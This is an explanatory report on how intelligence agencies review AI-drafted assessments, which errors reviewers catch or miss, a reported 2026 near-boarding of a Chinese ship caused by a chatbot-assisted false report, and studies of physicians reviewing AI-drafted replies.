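# Human review of AI-drafted intelligence reports: what analysts and editors catch and what they miss

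## How is an intelligence report reviewed, and where does AI now write the first draft?

Intelligence agencies gather information about foreign governments, armed groups and other subjects that concern the state, and write assessments of it for presidents, ministers and military commanders. In *AI and Expertise*, a US counterintelligence analyst writing under the pen name Martin describes this as delegation. A policymaker cannot sit in on another government's deliberations and a military planner cannot look at an enemy's missiles in person, so they leave it to an intelligence service to observe and interpret these things.

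Finished intelligence is an assessed and reviewed product written for decision-makers. It is based on raw reporting, such as intercepted calls, satellite images, agents' accounts, embassy cables and newspaper articles. Analysts have traditionally read the reporting and written the product themselves. In the last few years, agencies have begun to give parts of both tasks to language models, programs trained on very large amounts of writing that produce text in response to instructions. An AI draft is a first version of a report or summary that a language model writes and a person must then review. Officials who defend the practice cite this review as a safeguard. How much protection it gives depends on what material the reviewer has and what anyone could find out from that material.

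### The path of a daily-briefing item

The best-known finished intelligence product in the United States is the President's Daily Brief. Root, who spent 15 years as a CIA analyst, describes it in *What I Learned Writing for the President's Daily Brief* as a collection of articles on the country's top national security issues, which the president and his key staff receive every day of the year.

In an invented example, dockers at the main oil terminal of a fuel-exporting country are on strike, and the White House wants to know how long the strike will last. Forty reports are relevant to the question. They make up the source file, which is all the raw reporting available when the draft is written, whether or not the draft uses it.

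The analyst who covers the country first sorts the incoming reports by whether they matter. Twenty-five mostly repeat one another. She reads the other fifteen closely, then writes a few paragraphs with the main judgement at the top and cites the reports behind each point.

Her line manager reviews the draft first. He can rewrite the main judgement, ask for more evidence, send the piece back or drop it. *Making the Analytic Review Process Work* (Petersen, 2005), an article in the CIA's journal by an officer with more than 30 years' experience, treats finished intelligence as the product of the whole organisation and recommends three levels of review for every piece. Petersen distinguishes review, which means questioning the evidence and the judgements, from editing, a mechanical task that the first reviewer or a separate staff can do. He thinks the problem is the quality of the review at each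 layer, not the number of layers, which is the usual complaint.

Coordination comes next, though it can overlap with the manager's review. The analyst sends the draft to other offices and agencies with a stake in the subject, such as the energy economists or the people who follow the country's army. They can object to a sentence, suggest another, or hold out for a different judgement. *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US agencies, directs agencies that differ significantly to bring the difference to the reader's attention. An agency can also check how a draft uses that agency's own reporting. In a 2005 staff note in The Intercept's *Snowden Archive*, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, announced a new staff to review, edit and coordinate items based on its intercepts. A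 reviewer there may have first-hand knowledge of the intercepts but no knowledge of the embassy cables.

The item next goes to the briefing's own editors, who can cut it, reorder it and ask what a sentence means. They may be analysts rather than copy-editors, since the same NSA note offered a senior intelligence analyst an editor's post for 18 to 24 months. A senior officer then releases the item and a briefer takes it to the president.

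Everyone after the analyst works mainly from the draft and its citations. A manager can usually open a cited report, and a careful one will do so when a sentence looks odd, but rereading all forty would mean repeating the analyst's work. ODNI's standards don't require reviewers to open the source file, and there seems to be no public figure for how often they do. The review process can still work as long as the analyst has read the file.

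### Omission, false statement, ratification and catch rate

Suppose a language model now sorts the forty reports on the strike and writes the item. Its draft contains two incorrect sentences, both with citations: "The strike will probably last at least two more weeks. It has halted all exports from the terminal."

One of the forty reports is an intercepted call in which a union leader tells a colleague that they have accepted the pay offer and will end the strike on Friday. The draft doesn't mention it. This is an omission, which means that the draft leaves out something important in the source file or something an expert would expect. The sentence about exports is a false statement, which means a claim that the source file does not support. According to the embassy cable it cites, exports have fallen by half. Research papers often call this kind of mistake an error of commission.

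Suppose the analyst reads the draft, finds it clear, changes "halted" to "stopped" and approves it. She has ratified the draft, meaning she approved it without changing its substance or independently checking it against the sources. If she had checked it against the forty reports and found nothing to correct, she would have reviewed it properly, but the final text could be identical. Counting the drafts that went out unchanged is therefore not enough to tell how many of them anyone checked.

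The catch rate is the share of flaws in drafts that reviewers find and correct. If the analyst opens the cable and corrects the sentence on exports but never finds the intercept, she has caught one of two flaws, or 50 per cent. An overall rate can hide large differences between types of flaw. Suppose a batch of drafts contains 30 false statements and 20 omissions, and reviewers correct 24 of the false statements and 4 of the omissions. The overall catch rate is 56 per cent (28 of 50), but the rate is 80 per cent for false statements and 20 per cent for omissions.

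The invented numbers are skewed that way because a suspicious reviewer can follow the citation from the false statement to the cable that contradicts it and settle the matter in a minute, but nothing in the draft would lead the reviewer to the intercept.

### What Directive 203 requires, and what the text alone can show

Intelligence Community Directive 203, the ODNI document described above, sets the US standards for analysis. James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, signed the current version in January 2015, and his successors' staff have amended it since. It applies to every analytic product of the US intelligence community. Under its five standards, analysis must be objective, independent of political considerations, timely, based on all available sources, and consistent with nine further "tradecraft" standards for handling evidence and argument.

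ODNI does not sort the nine by what a reviewer needs in order to apply them, but one can do so.

| Tradecraft standard | What a reviewer can check in the text | What takes other material |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the quality and credibility of sources | Whether the draft describes them | Whether the descriptions fit the raw reports |
| Express and explain uncertainty | Whether the likelihood terms come from the fixed scale | Whether the evidence supports "likely" |
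| Separate information from assumptions and judgements | Whether the wording marks the difference | Whether a sentence presented as reporting is in any report |
| Analyse alternatives | Whether the draft discusses any | Whether it lacks a better-supported one |
| Show relevance to the reader | Most of it, for someone who knows the reader | Little |
| Argue clearly and logically | Main message first, no contradictions | Whether contrary information went unmentioned |
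| Explain change from earlier judgements | Whether the draft mentions any change | The earlier products |
| Judge accurately | Whether the judgement is clear and precise | The source file, and later events |
| Use visual information where it helps | Whether a map or chart is clear | The data behind it |

Some of the rules in the middle column are precise enough for a checklist. ODNI ties each term of likelihood to a range. "Likely" and "probable" both mean 55 to 80 per cent, "very likely" means 80 to 95, and "roughly even chance" means 45 to 55. ODNI also forbids combining a confidence level with a degree of likelihood in one sentence, because confidence refers to the basis for a judgement and likelihood refers to the event. "We have high confidence that the strike will probably continue" breaks this rule, and a reviewer can spot that without knowing anything about the country.

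The AI draft on the strike breaks none of these rules. "Probably" is an approved term, the main message comes first, and the two sentences are consistent and each have a citation. A reviewer might fairly complain that the draft offers no alternative outcome. Adding a line about the chance of an early settlement might fix that and would improve the item, but whoever wrote the line would still not know that the union had settled.

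The draft most plainly fails the standard on sources, under which analysis should draw on all relevant information available. A reviewer cannot tell from the page whether it does. The draft must also acknowledge significant contrary information, but a reviewer cannot check this without knowing that such information exists.

The directive also requires agency heads to run programmes that evaluate published products against the standards, and to report on them every year. ODNI runs a periodic review across the whole community, and an ombuds hears analysts' concerns about bias or politicisation. These programmes could in principle catch weak AI drafts, but only after readers have them. The directive has no separate rules for AI-drafted text. It requires analysts to work "with awareness of their own assumptions and reasoning", which presupposes that the person who signs the product also did the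 reasoning.

### What changes when a model sorts and drafts

Before models wrote first drafts, the analyst learned the reporting by writing from it. She read intercepts to decide whether to use them, so if her manager asked whether anything contradicted her conclusion, she could answer from memory. When a model does both the triage and the drafting, she first sees the subject as her manager does, in a finished draft with citations, which she reads in order to approve.

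Adding reviewers does not automatically make up for this. If three people each have an even, independent chance of noticing a flaw, it gets past all of them one time in eight. That estimate is reasonable for a clumsy inference, which anyone can see on the page. But reviewers who haven't read the missing intercept, and see no hint of it on the page, have almost no chance of noticing the gap, so a fourth reviewer with the same page changes very little. Only someone who knows of the intercept for another reason could catch the omission, such as an NSA colleague who handled the call and sees the draft in coordination.

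What an analyst knows when she reviews a draft depends largely on whether the model selected the reports, wrote the draft, or did both. If she picked out the fifteen important reports herself and asked the model only to write them up, she still knows what ought to be in the draft. If the model selects the reports and she writes the draft, she controls every sentence but knows only the reports it selected. If the model does both, her position is closest to that of an outside reader.

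The human analyst could also have missed the intercept, because she set aside 25 reports after a quick look. A model can process all 40 in moments and may bring up a report she would have skipped. For some kinds of collection, nobody could read the whole intake, so there is no human alternative to compare the model with. Human drafts leave things out too, so the case against AI drafts has to rest on whether a person who did not do the sorting can tell when it went wrong.

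The rest of the process has not sped up to match the drafting. *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It*, a June 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, describes analysts who get machine-generated correlations in seconds and then wait hours or days for coordination, source validation and approval. That delay is an argument for trimming the human steps. *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), from SCSP, a Washington think tank on technology and security, had already named analytic review as a candidate for automation.

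### What agencies have announced and what they use

The public knows about these systems mostly from officials' speeches and press accounts of them, so even the firmest claims rest largely on the agencies' word.

Machine triage is the best-established use. According to The Cipher Brief, an NSA language programme identifies speakers and translates across more than 90 languages, so analysts can sort millions of intercepted communications and focus on the relevant ones. The same article describes OSIRIS, a CIA platform that uses language models to summarise large volumes of publicly available material and answers analysts' follow-up questions through a chatbot. An OSIRIS summary comes close to an AI draft as defined above, but an analyst may use it as background for her own work, in which case nobody reviews it for release.

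The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) analyses satellite imagery and maps. Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* reported that its director at the time, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, told a conference in June 2025 that the agency was circulating products that no human hands had touched. Each is labelled "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence) and has a matrix showing whether a machine interpreted the image, sent out the product, or both. Whitworth wanted commanders, the defence secretary and the president to know the machine's role so that they could ask further questions.

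These products are a weak guide to written assessments. They come from a long effort to detect objects in images, where a person can count the aircraft in the picture, and Whitworth did not describe a language model that writes arguments. He also said that a human may need to double-check the output in targeting, warning and the safety of navigation. But no one reviews a wholly machine-made product before release, so readers who see the label have to question it themselves. For generative AI, the kind that writes text, NGA has announced only that it is preparing a rollout.

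The CIA's main statement came on 9 April 2026, when Deputy Director Michael Ellis spoke at an event in Washington. According to Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, he said AI "co-workers" in the agency's analytic platforms will help draft key judgements, edit for clarity and compare drafts against tradecraft standards. They will also assist with triage and flag trends for people to examine. He said the AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts". Ellis also said that within a decade officers will manage teams of AI agents, which are programs that carry out chains of tasks by themselves.

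That assurance is hard to reconcile with the first item on his list. Key judgements are the conclusions at the head of an assessment, and a busy reader may read little else. Drafting them means deciding, at least provisionally, what the reporting shows. The comparison with tradecraft standards raises a separate problem, because a model given only the draft can check only the items in the middle column of the table above. Leaving those checks to the model might give human reviewers more time for the source file, but they might also be less inclined to open it if the draft is already marked as compliant.

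Ellis also disclosed that the CIA had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report, for the first time in its history. Press accounts differ in how strongly they describe this. Government Executive uses roughly that wording. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, which relays a Politico article, calls the report "fully autonomous", and Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) says it was written without human involvement. None of the three identifies the report's subject or readers, or says whether anyone reviewed the model's output before its release. The report may not have been finished intelligence, since officials also use "intelligence report" for a single piece of raw reporting that an agency passes on. Using AI to summarize one source's account would be a much smaller step than using it to write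 an assessment for the president.

According to The Decoder, Ellis stressed that people will go on making the important decisions. His director, Ratcliffe (2026), promised "smart risks" and corrections along the way in *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit* on 30 June, and likewise said that only people can decide which path to follow. Neither assurance specifies who must read what before a report goes out. A senior officer who reads only the AI draft before releasing it has still made the decision. The agency may have stricter internal rules, but The Cipher Brief reports Ellis as saying that analysts are still experimenting with how to evaluate, validate and cite what AI produces, which suggests that the rules were not yet firm in the spring of 2026.

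The news since then is mostly about organisation. *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026) reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the intelligence agencies to buy and deploy AI faster. The CIA has rebuilt its digital directorate and opened a single office to deal with companies. The NSA planned a new mission centre for AI, which was to start work in October and reach full capacity in January 2027. These changes make wider use of AI drafts more likely, but Collins does not say how many reports a model drafted or how anyone reviews them.

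Semafor reports that MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, was already using AI in 2024, but does not say whether MI6 used it to draft reports.

In the spring of 2026, a false AI-assisted report nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship.

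## How did a false AI-assisted report nearly lead US forces to board a Chinese ship?

Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September, months after it happened, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. When the incident occurred, the US was at war with Iran and had vowed not to let it have nuclear weapons. A report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme would have seemed urgent to commanders, and quite possibly plausible.

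### From a cargo list to aircraft in the air

The incident began with intelligence reporting from US Special Operations Command Pacific, a special forces headquarters in Hawaii, about the ship's cargo manifest. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, which follows CNN's text closely, a special operations analyst asked a chatbot about that reporting. The chatbot combined publicly available information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other signals) and wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear weapons components. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

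The military began to prepare an interception. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces a CNN passage in which four people familiar with the episode described the plans to intercept the ship. Two of them said that armed personnel were preparing to board it. One of those two, and one other source, said that military planes were in the air. Just before the operation was due to begin, officials examined the report more closely. They discovered that the analyst had used AI to help produce it and that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong, and the boarding did not go ahead.

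### How firm the account is

All of this comes from anonymous people who spoke to CNN. Dozens of articles have retold the story without adding witnesses, and the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near misses involving AI, lists only one report for the case. Some retellings also change details. One CNN source called the intelligence report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war", but The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* attributes these remarks to two different people. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* says all four sources described the boarding party and the aircraft, which makes those details look better supported than they are.

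The claim about a war has the weakest support, since it is one person's opinion. CNN itself wrote that an operation against a Chinese vessel could have risked spiralling into armed conflict. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* says a boarding would almost certainly have caused a significant diplomatic incident, which seems a safer guess.

Neither the Pentagon nor the command in Hawaii answered CNN's questions, and three gaps in the account affect what anyone can learn from it.

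The first is the cargo, which CNN could not identify. If the manifest listed tractor parts, anyone who opened it would have seen the mistake. But many goods that a nuclear programme needs also have civilian uses, and if the ship was carrying something of that kind, the analyst might have needed a specialist to interpret the entry.

Nobody has said publicly which chatbot the analyst used, or whether it was a commercial product or a government one. A former senior US official told CNN that the internal tools are mostly "copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick", so the two may be about equally prone to error. But they could have access to quite different material. A government system with access to classified files might have found the intercepts itself, and the analyst may never have read them. Hindustan Times describes the chatbot as fusing the two kinds of intelligence, which is consistent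 with that. The Indian Express writes that the analyst fed both kinds to the chatbot, which would mean that the analyst at least chose the material.

For a study of human review, the most important unknown is whether anyone reviewed the report. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* points out that there is no information on which checks the report went through before it reached the people preparing the operation. It is also unclear whether the analyst knew that the chatbot had misread the cargo, although The Maritime Executive states that the analyst did not detect the error. A manager may have approved the report, or reviewed it and missed the error, or the analyst may have sent it out alone. In wartime, a report from a military command could well go through much less review than an item for the President's Daily Brief.

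### Where someone could have checked the claim

CNN's account and the usual steps of review suggest six points at which someone could have checked the claim about the cargo against the reporting behind it.

| Point | Who could have checked | Against what | What the public knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot identifies the cargo | The analyst | The manifest reporting and the intercepts | The analyst went on to use the answer |
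| AI writes up the finding | The analyst | The same reporting, sentence by sentence | The false claim stayed in |
| Release | A manager or editor | The reporting cited in the draft | Nothing, including whether anyone reviewed it |
| Circulation | The command in Hawaii, or whoever collected the intercepts | Their own reporting | No account mentions an objection |
| Planning | Intelligence staff supporting the operation | The underlying reporting, on request | Preparations continued |
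| Just before the operation | Officials | Not specified | They found the error |

The analyst had the first and best chance to catch the error, because the question was narrow and the manifest reporting was already to hand. According to CNN, the problem was a false statement rather than an omission, so a reviewer had a specific claim to trace. "Entirely false" describes the claim about the ship, not what the reporting contained. CNN attributes the error to the chatbot's identification of the material, so the manifest probably did not support the claim. But if the reporting was ambiguous, an analyst who opened it would have had reason to doubt the claim without being able to settle the matter.

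The second use of AI probably made things worse. A model asked to put a finding into report format is given the finding in its instructions, so it is unlikely to check it against the manifest. It could correct the layout and grammar and leave the claim about nuclear components unchanged. If the chatbot's first answer included a caveat or a link to a source, the rewriting may also have removed it. The analyst might even have felt that the report had been through two stages of work, although only the first involved the evidence.

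Coordination could have caught the error without anyone rereading the whole source file. The people in Hawaii knew what they had reported about the manifest, so if someone had sent them the draft, they could have said that their reporting did not mention nuclear components.

The late check worked, which is evidence against the view that human review is worthless. None of the accounts explains what made the officials look more closely, and a routine step before any boarding would be much more reassuring than one officer's hunch. They were apparently able to establish the error in the short time left before the operation, so the check may have been fairly easy and possible to make much earlier.

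This one success doesn't show that reviewers catch most such errors. *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* (Israel National News, 2026) reports that a source told CNN this type of "hallucination", a false output presented as fact, was not an isolated occurrence in the intelligence community. No one has published how many such errors have occurred or how many reached readers. The ship report got a second look when US forces were about to act on it, but a similar mistake in a background paper on Chinese shipping might never be checked again.

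### How the format could hide the origin

The Maritime Executive describes the report as "formatted like any other" and says commanders treated it as accurate. Ynet adds that military decision-makers are used to treating this kind of document as reliable. That may be Ynet's own interpretation, but it is a reasonable one.

When people wrote every report, the format was weak evidence that the work had been done. Someone who had filled in the standard headings and described the sources had probably read at least some of them. Commanders rely on signs like these because they cannot reread the intelligence behind every document they receive. A chatbot can produce the same headings in seconds from any claim a user supplies, so readers can no longer infer from a report's appearance that an analyst worked through the evidence.

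HeadTopics' *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship* summarises an opinion essay arguing that an AI-assisted assessment can gain the authority of vetted intelligence as it moves through a chain of command. Each reader may take the previous reader's acceptance as a sign that somebody has checked it. If five offices forward a report without opening the manifest, the sixth receives an unverified report with five apparent endorsements.

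The mixture of sources could also have misled readers, because a claim that draws on both public information and intercepts appears to have two independent kinds of evidence behind it. Suppose the public information showed where the ship was going, the intercepts showed who had ordered the cargo, and only the chatbot supplied the claim that the cargo was nuclear. Both citations would be genuine, but neither would support that claim.

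A label like the one NGA puts on its machine-made products might have given the planners a reason to ask for the manifest before launching aircraft, though it would not have shown what the ship was carrying. Officials seem to have learned that AI was involved only when they dug into the report, which suggests that it had no such label or that they didn't notice one.

### What the rules required

The Pentagon's main AI policy at the time encouraged wide use of the technology. In January 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth released an "Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Strategy" and promised in a speech on it to "unleash experimentation" and "eliminate bureaucratic barriers". According to the accompanying memo, quoted in Hindustan Times, the Pentagon aims to give three million civilian and military personnel direct access to leading AI models "at all classification levels".

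The analyst may have had a choice of AI tools, since Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* lists partnerships with several technology companies. One candidate is GenAI.mil, the department's own platform, which more than 1.3 million personnel had used within five months, according to TechRadar. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* says nobody knows whether the analyst used it. If the analyst did, that use roughly matched the department's promise, quoted in the same article, that users could "conduct deep research" and "format documents" with it.

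Officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different AI tools under different orders and safety standards, and that there is no single set of standards for verifying what the tools generate. Some offices may still have strict rules, and Directive 203's sourcing standards apply to analytic products however an analyst drafts them. But there seems to have been no common requirement that, for example, the person who releases an AI-assisted report must first open the reporting behind its main claim.

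The problem extends beyond intelligence to the Pentagon's reports to the legislators who oversee it. According to *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress*, a June 2026 article, the department uses AI to write some of these reports, and its process for reviewing their accuracy is unclear.

Hegseth gave the official position on human sign-off to the Senate Armed Services Committee in the spring. "We follow the law and humans make decisions," he said, according to a CNN story carried by the local broadcaster KTVZ. The ship case would have met that standard even if the boarding had gone ahead, because a person chose to send the report and people prepared the operation. Another of CNN's sources said there is "no real guidance" on how having a human in the loop will prevent civilian casualties or fratricide (attacks on one's own side).

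### The senators' letter

Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, soon wrote to Hegseth and to the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, to demand investigations by inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of US government departments. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* reports that the senators want the watchdogs to have unrestricted access and the public to learn more of the results. *Демократы в Сенате США потребовали расследовать ошибочный отчет ИИ о китайском судне* (2026), an account of CNN's coverage by the Azerbaijani news agency Report, adds that the access should extend to any other cases not yet public. An inquiry on those terms could establish who reviewed the ship report, and perhaps how often reviewers miss such errors.

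The senators' letter cites the public reporting, so it is not a second source for the incident. The senators also criticise the Trump administration for revoking National Security Memorandum 25, a Biden-era directive on AI in national security, and say the Pentagon's strategy treats governance requirements as obstacles to adoption. They want tradecraft standards to ensure that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". No review process, with or without AI, can guarantee that, and a rule about who must check which claims against which sources would be easier to enforce.

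China's public reaction was fairly mild, at least in the state-run Global Times. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026) quoted Chinese academics who called for the two countries to work together on AI safety. Their comments are not a government statement.

The senators also asked about a strike in late February that hit a school in Minab, Iran, and killed an estimated 120 children. They cite public reports that an AI targeting platform had relied on outdated data. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on a Los Angeles Times report, gives a somewhat different explanation. Investigators found that an intelligence analyst had written a note identifying the site as a school, but the military missed it, partly because its systems did not communicate with one another. How far AI contributed is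 still in dispute. Officials could investigate the claim in the ship report once they became suspicious, but the people planning the Minab strike apparently never saw the analyst's note.

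## Do expert reviewers notice what an AI draft leaves out?

The false claim about the Chinese ship's cargo was on the page, so officials could investigate it once they doubted it. When a draft leaves something out, reviewers have no claim to check. With the invented item on the dockers' strike, a reviewer could open every cited report, correct every sentence that goes beyond its source, and still release an item that gives the wrong answer to the White House's only question.

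Searching for omissions can also involve more material than verifying claims. The number of claims to verify depends on the length of the draft, which is a few paragraphs for a daily-briefing item, while a search for omissions can cover the whole source file. A reviewer who has found nothing missing halfway through the file can't yet say that the draft is complete.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, give a similar explanation for why language models that check medical notes detect invented or altered content much better than missing content. A model asked whether anything is missing has no text to point to. Human experts, though, often know what a report should cover before they read it, which could make up for some of the difference.

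### Which omissions can expertise reveal?

Suppose the strike item doesn't discuss whether the army could load the tankers. An energy economist who remembers earlier strikes would probably ask about this without opening any reports, because she knows what determines how long a terminal stays closed.

The union leader's call is different because the reviewer can't infer its content from her knowledge of the country. She might think an early settlement is possible, but she wouldn't know that the union has already agreed to one.

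Expertise sometimes helps indirectly. A reviewer who knows that the NSA usually has good coverage of this union may find it odd that the draft cites no intercepts. She doesn't know what they contain, but she has a reason to ask about them. An editor from another part of the agency would probably not notice, and if the draft cited even one unimportant intercept, the reviewer would no longer have this clue.

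AI drafting could change the mix of omissions that reviewers face. A language model trained on many reports may seldom omit a standard topic such as the army's role. If so, a larger share of the omissions in AI drafts will be ones that reviewers can find only by checking the draft against the source file. A reviewer who looks for the usual gaps and finds none may then conclude too quickly that the draft is complete.

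### The car that wouldn't start

People can easily overlook gaps even when they have the knowledge to fill them. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed this in *Fault Trees*, a set of experiments with a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start. Its main branches included the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition and vandalism, and the last branch was "all other problems". Participants estimated how often each branch would be the cause. Some saw the whole diagram, while others saw a version with three of the main branches removed.

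Someone who noticed the gaps would count the missing causes under "all other problems". Participants who saw the full diagram gave that branch about 8 per cent, and gave the starting system, the ignition and vandalism a combined 39 per cent. A group that didn't see those three branches should therefore have put about 47 per cent under "all other problems". They put about 14 per cent there, so they added back only about a sixth of the missing 39 points. Experienced mechanics were also insensitive to missing branches, although they obviously knew that ignition systems fail.

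Richards Heuer, a former CIA officer, used this experiment in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), which the CIA published for its analysts. He argued that missing information is normal in intelligence, and that analysts probably find it harder to recognise and allow for than people did in the concrete case of the car. He advised them to list the relevant matters on which they lack information, consider the different ways each could turn out, and adjust their confidence to match. He also advised them to ask whether a lack of information on a point is normal or is itself a sign of something.

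The experiment tests review only indirectly, because the participants were estimating frequencies, not reviewing a draft. Heuer's claim that intelligence is harder was a judgement based on his experience. Still, the missing branches were ones that experts should notice, so the result is a reason to doubt that reviewers will reliably notice even omissions of that kind.

Heuer was also thinking mainly about information that nobody had collected. With an AI draft, the missing information may already be in the source file, which makes his advice more useful. An analyst who writes down "we don't know whether the union has accepted the offer" has a specific question, and she can search the file for the answer.

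### How many uncited reports would a reviewer have to open?

Without a question of that kind, a reviewer can only sample. Suppose the source file contains 200 reports and the draft cites 40. Of the 160 uncited reports, 2 contain something that should have changed the item. The reviewer doesn't know how many such reports there are or which ones they are, so she opens 20 of the uncited reports at random.

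She misses the first important report if it is among the 140 that she leaves unopened, which has a probability of 140/160. Given that, the second is among the other 139 unopened reports with a probability of 139/159. Her chance of meeting at least one of them is therefore

1 − (140 × 139)/(160 × 159) ≈ 0.24.

The table gives the same calculation for larger samples, with reading times that assume three minutes per report.

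| Uncited reports opened | Reading time | Chance of meeting at least one | Chance of meeting both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 hour | 24% | 1.5% |
| 40 | 2 hours | 44% | 6% |
| 80 | 4 hours | 75% | 25% |
| 124 | 6 hours 12 minutes | 95% | 60% |

The last column matters if neither report is enough alone to correct the forecast. For example, one might show that the union leaders had accepted the offer, and the other that the members still had to vote on it. A reviewer who found only the first would replace one wrong forecast with another.

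Sampling is a poor way to find a single intercept, but it works much better for facts that appear in many reports. If ten of the 160 reports contained the same important point, a sample of 20 would include at least one of them about 75 per cent of the time.

In practice a good reviewer would choose reports by title, date and origin rather than at random. If that narrowed the search to 40 reports that included both important ones, opening 20 of them would give her about a 76 per cent chance of seeing at least one. But if the model left out the intercept because its title was "Routine contacts at the port", she may well skip it for the same reason. Random sampling is inefficient, but it does include some of the reports that look dull.

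### Twenty physicians and four flawed replies

The closest direct test of reviewers comes from medicine. Some health systems use AI to draft replies to the messages patients send through online portals, and a physician then edits and sends each reply. Biro and colleagues (2025) tested this arrangement in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*. The arrangement resembles the review of an AI draft in an intelligence agency because a qualified person receives a finished text, can change anything in it, and is responsible for what goes out.

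PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a study in which 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore–Washington area each reviewed 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the replies contained seeded errors, which are flaws that researchers deliberately add to measure whether reviewers find them.

Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four drafts. Two contained objective errors. One misspelt the name of a medicine, and the other gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. The remaining two contained harmful omissions. One did not identify urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The other gave general information about stomach viruses in reply to a message about a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

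According to Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with each of the four flaws. Five physicians flagged the ketoacidosis case. Only one corrected all four flaws, so the other 19 each sent at least one flawed reply.

These percentages are imprecise because the study was small. If 13 of 20 physicians miss a flaw, the miss rate is 65 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 43 to 82 per cent. For 15 of 20, it runs from about 53 to 89 per cent. The study is good evidence that physicians often miss such flaws, but it is too small to show which of the four are hardest to catch. The published summaries also differ slightly, with PcMED Project giving an average miss rate of 66.6 per cent and the counts for the individual flaws implying at least 67.5 per cent.

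For each flawed draft, seven to nine of the physicians (35 to 45 per cent) sent the text without any edits. Since 13 to 15 missed the flaw, between four and eight must have edited the draft but left the flaw in place, as the analyst in the strike example did when she replaced "halted" with "stopped". An agency that treated edits as evidence of review would have counted these physicians as having checked the draft.

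PcMED Project reports that 90 per cent of the physicians found the drafts trustworthy and 75 per cent thought them safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that complacency may be part of the explanation, since 14 of the 18 drafts had nothing seriously wrong.

### Why were the omissions no harder to catch?

Fox and colleagues read their results as showing that the physicians caught omissions and objective errors at about the same rate. They tentatively conclude that the weakness they measured in language models is not a general feature of review. If omissions are harder to find because they leave no words to check, the physicians should have caught more of the objective errors, so this result qualifies the argument at the start of this section. However, the two rates could have come out alike for several reasons.

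An error's presence in the text helps only a reviewer who checks it. A physician can recognize outdated vaccination advice if she knows the current guidance or looks it up, but a reader who expects a familiar medicine can easily miss a misspelling of its name. If most of the physicians read the drafts at an ordinary pace and looked nothing up, they would have caught only what struck them as odd, and objective errors would not have been especially easy to catch. A reviewer can establish whether a statement is false by investigating it, but it seems that many of these physicians never did.

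The omissions were also unusually visible. Each physician had the patient's message as well as the draft, and Medical Economics describes the signs of ketoacidosis in the child's case as textbook. Fox and colleagues count this as review without the source document. That may be right if they mean the patient's full record, but the message apparently contained the information that should have changed the reply.

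The ketoacidosis draft also combined an omission with an error. It left out the dangerous diagnosis and offered a harmless one, so a physician could object to the sentence about stomach viruses. The strike item does this too, because its forecast of two more weeks is wrong. But the physician could tell from the symptoms that the advice was wrong, whereas the forecast looks reasonable to anyone who hasn't seen the intercept.

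The sample is too small to show that the rates are equal. There were two flaws of each type, so the 20 physicians had 40 chances to catch an omission and 40 to catch an objective error. The published ranges imply that they caught 10 to 12 omissions and 10 to 14 errors. The 95 per cent interval for the difference is about plus or minus 20 percentage points, so physicians could be moderately better at catching objective errors without this sample showing it. A different pair of omissions might also have given another result.

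A reasonable first guess is that intelligence reviewers catch a quarter to a third of the omissions they could notice from their own expertise. That could be too low, because an analyst may have followed a country for ten years, while the physicians were replying to fictitious patients, and because an intelligence item normally has more than one reviewer. The study gives no estimate for omissions that can be found only by checking the source file. A reviewer who hasn't opened the file would presumably do worse than physicians who had the relevant symptoms in front of them.

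### Does having the source alongside solve the problem?

Other studies have measured how much human reviewers find, but their tasks differ too much for a strict ranking. In the most relevant, *CARE* (2026), Bedi, Lin and colleagues built a tool that marks likely omissions and unsupported claims in AI-written medical summaries. In a preliminary study of 75 clinician reviews, clinicians found 50.4 per cent of the omissions before getting any help from the tool. They had the source document alongside the summary, so Fox and colleagues treat the figure as an optimistic upper bound.

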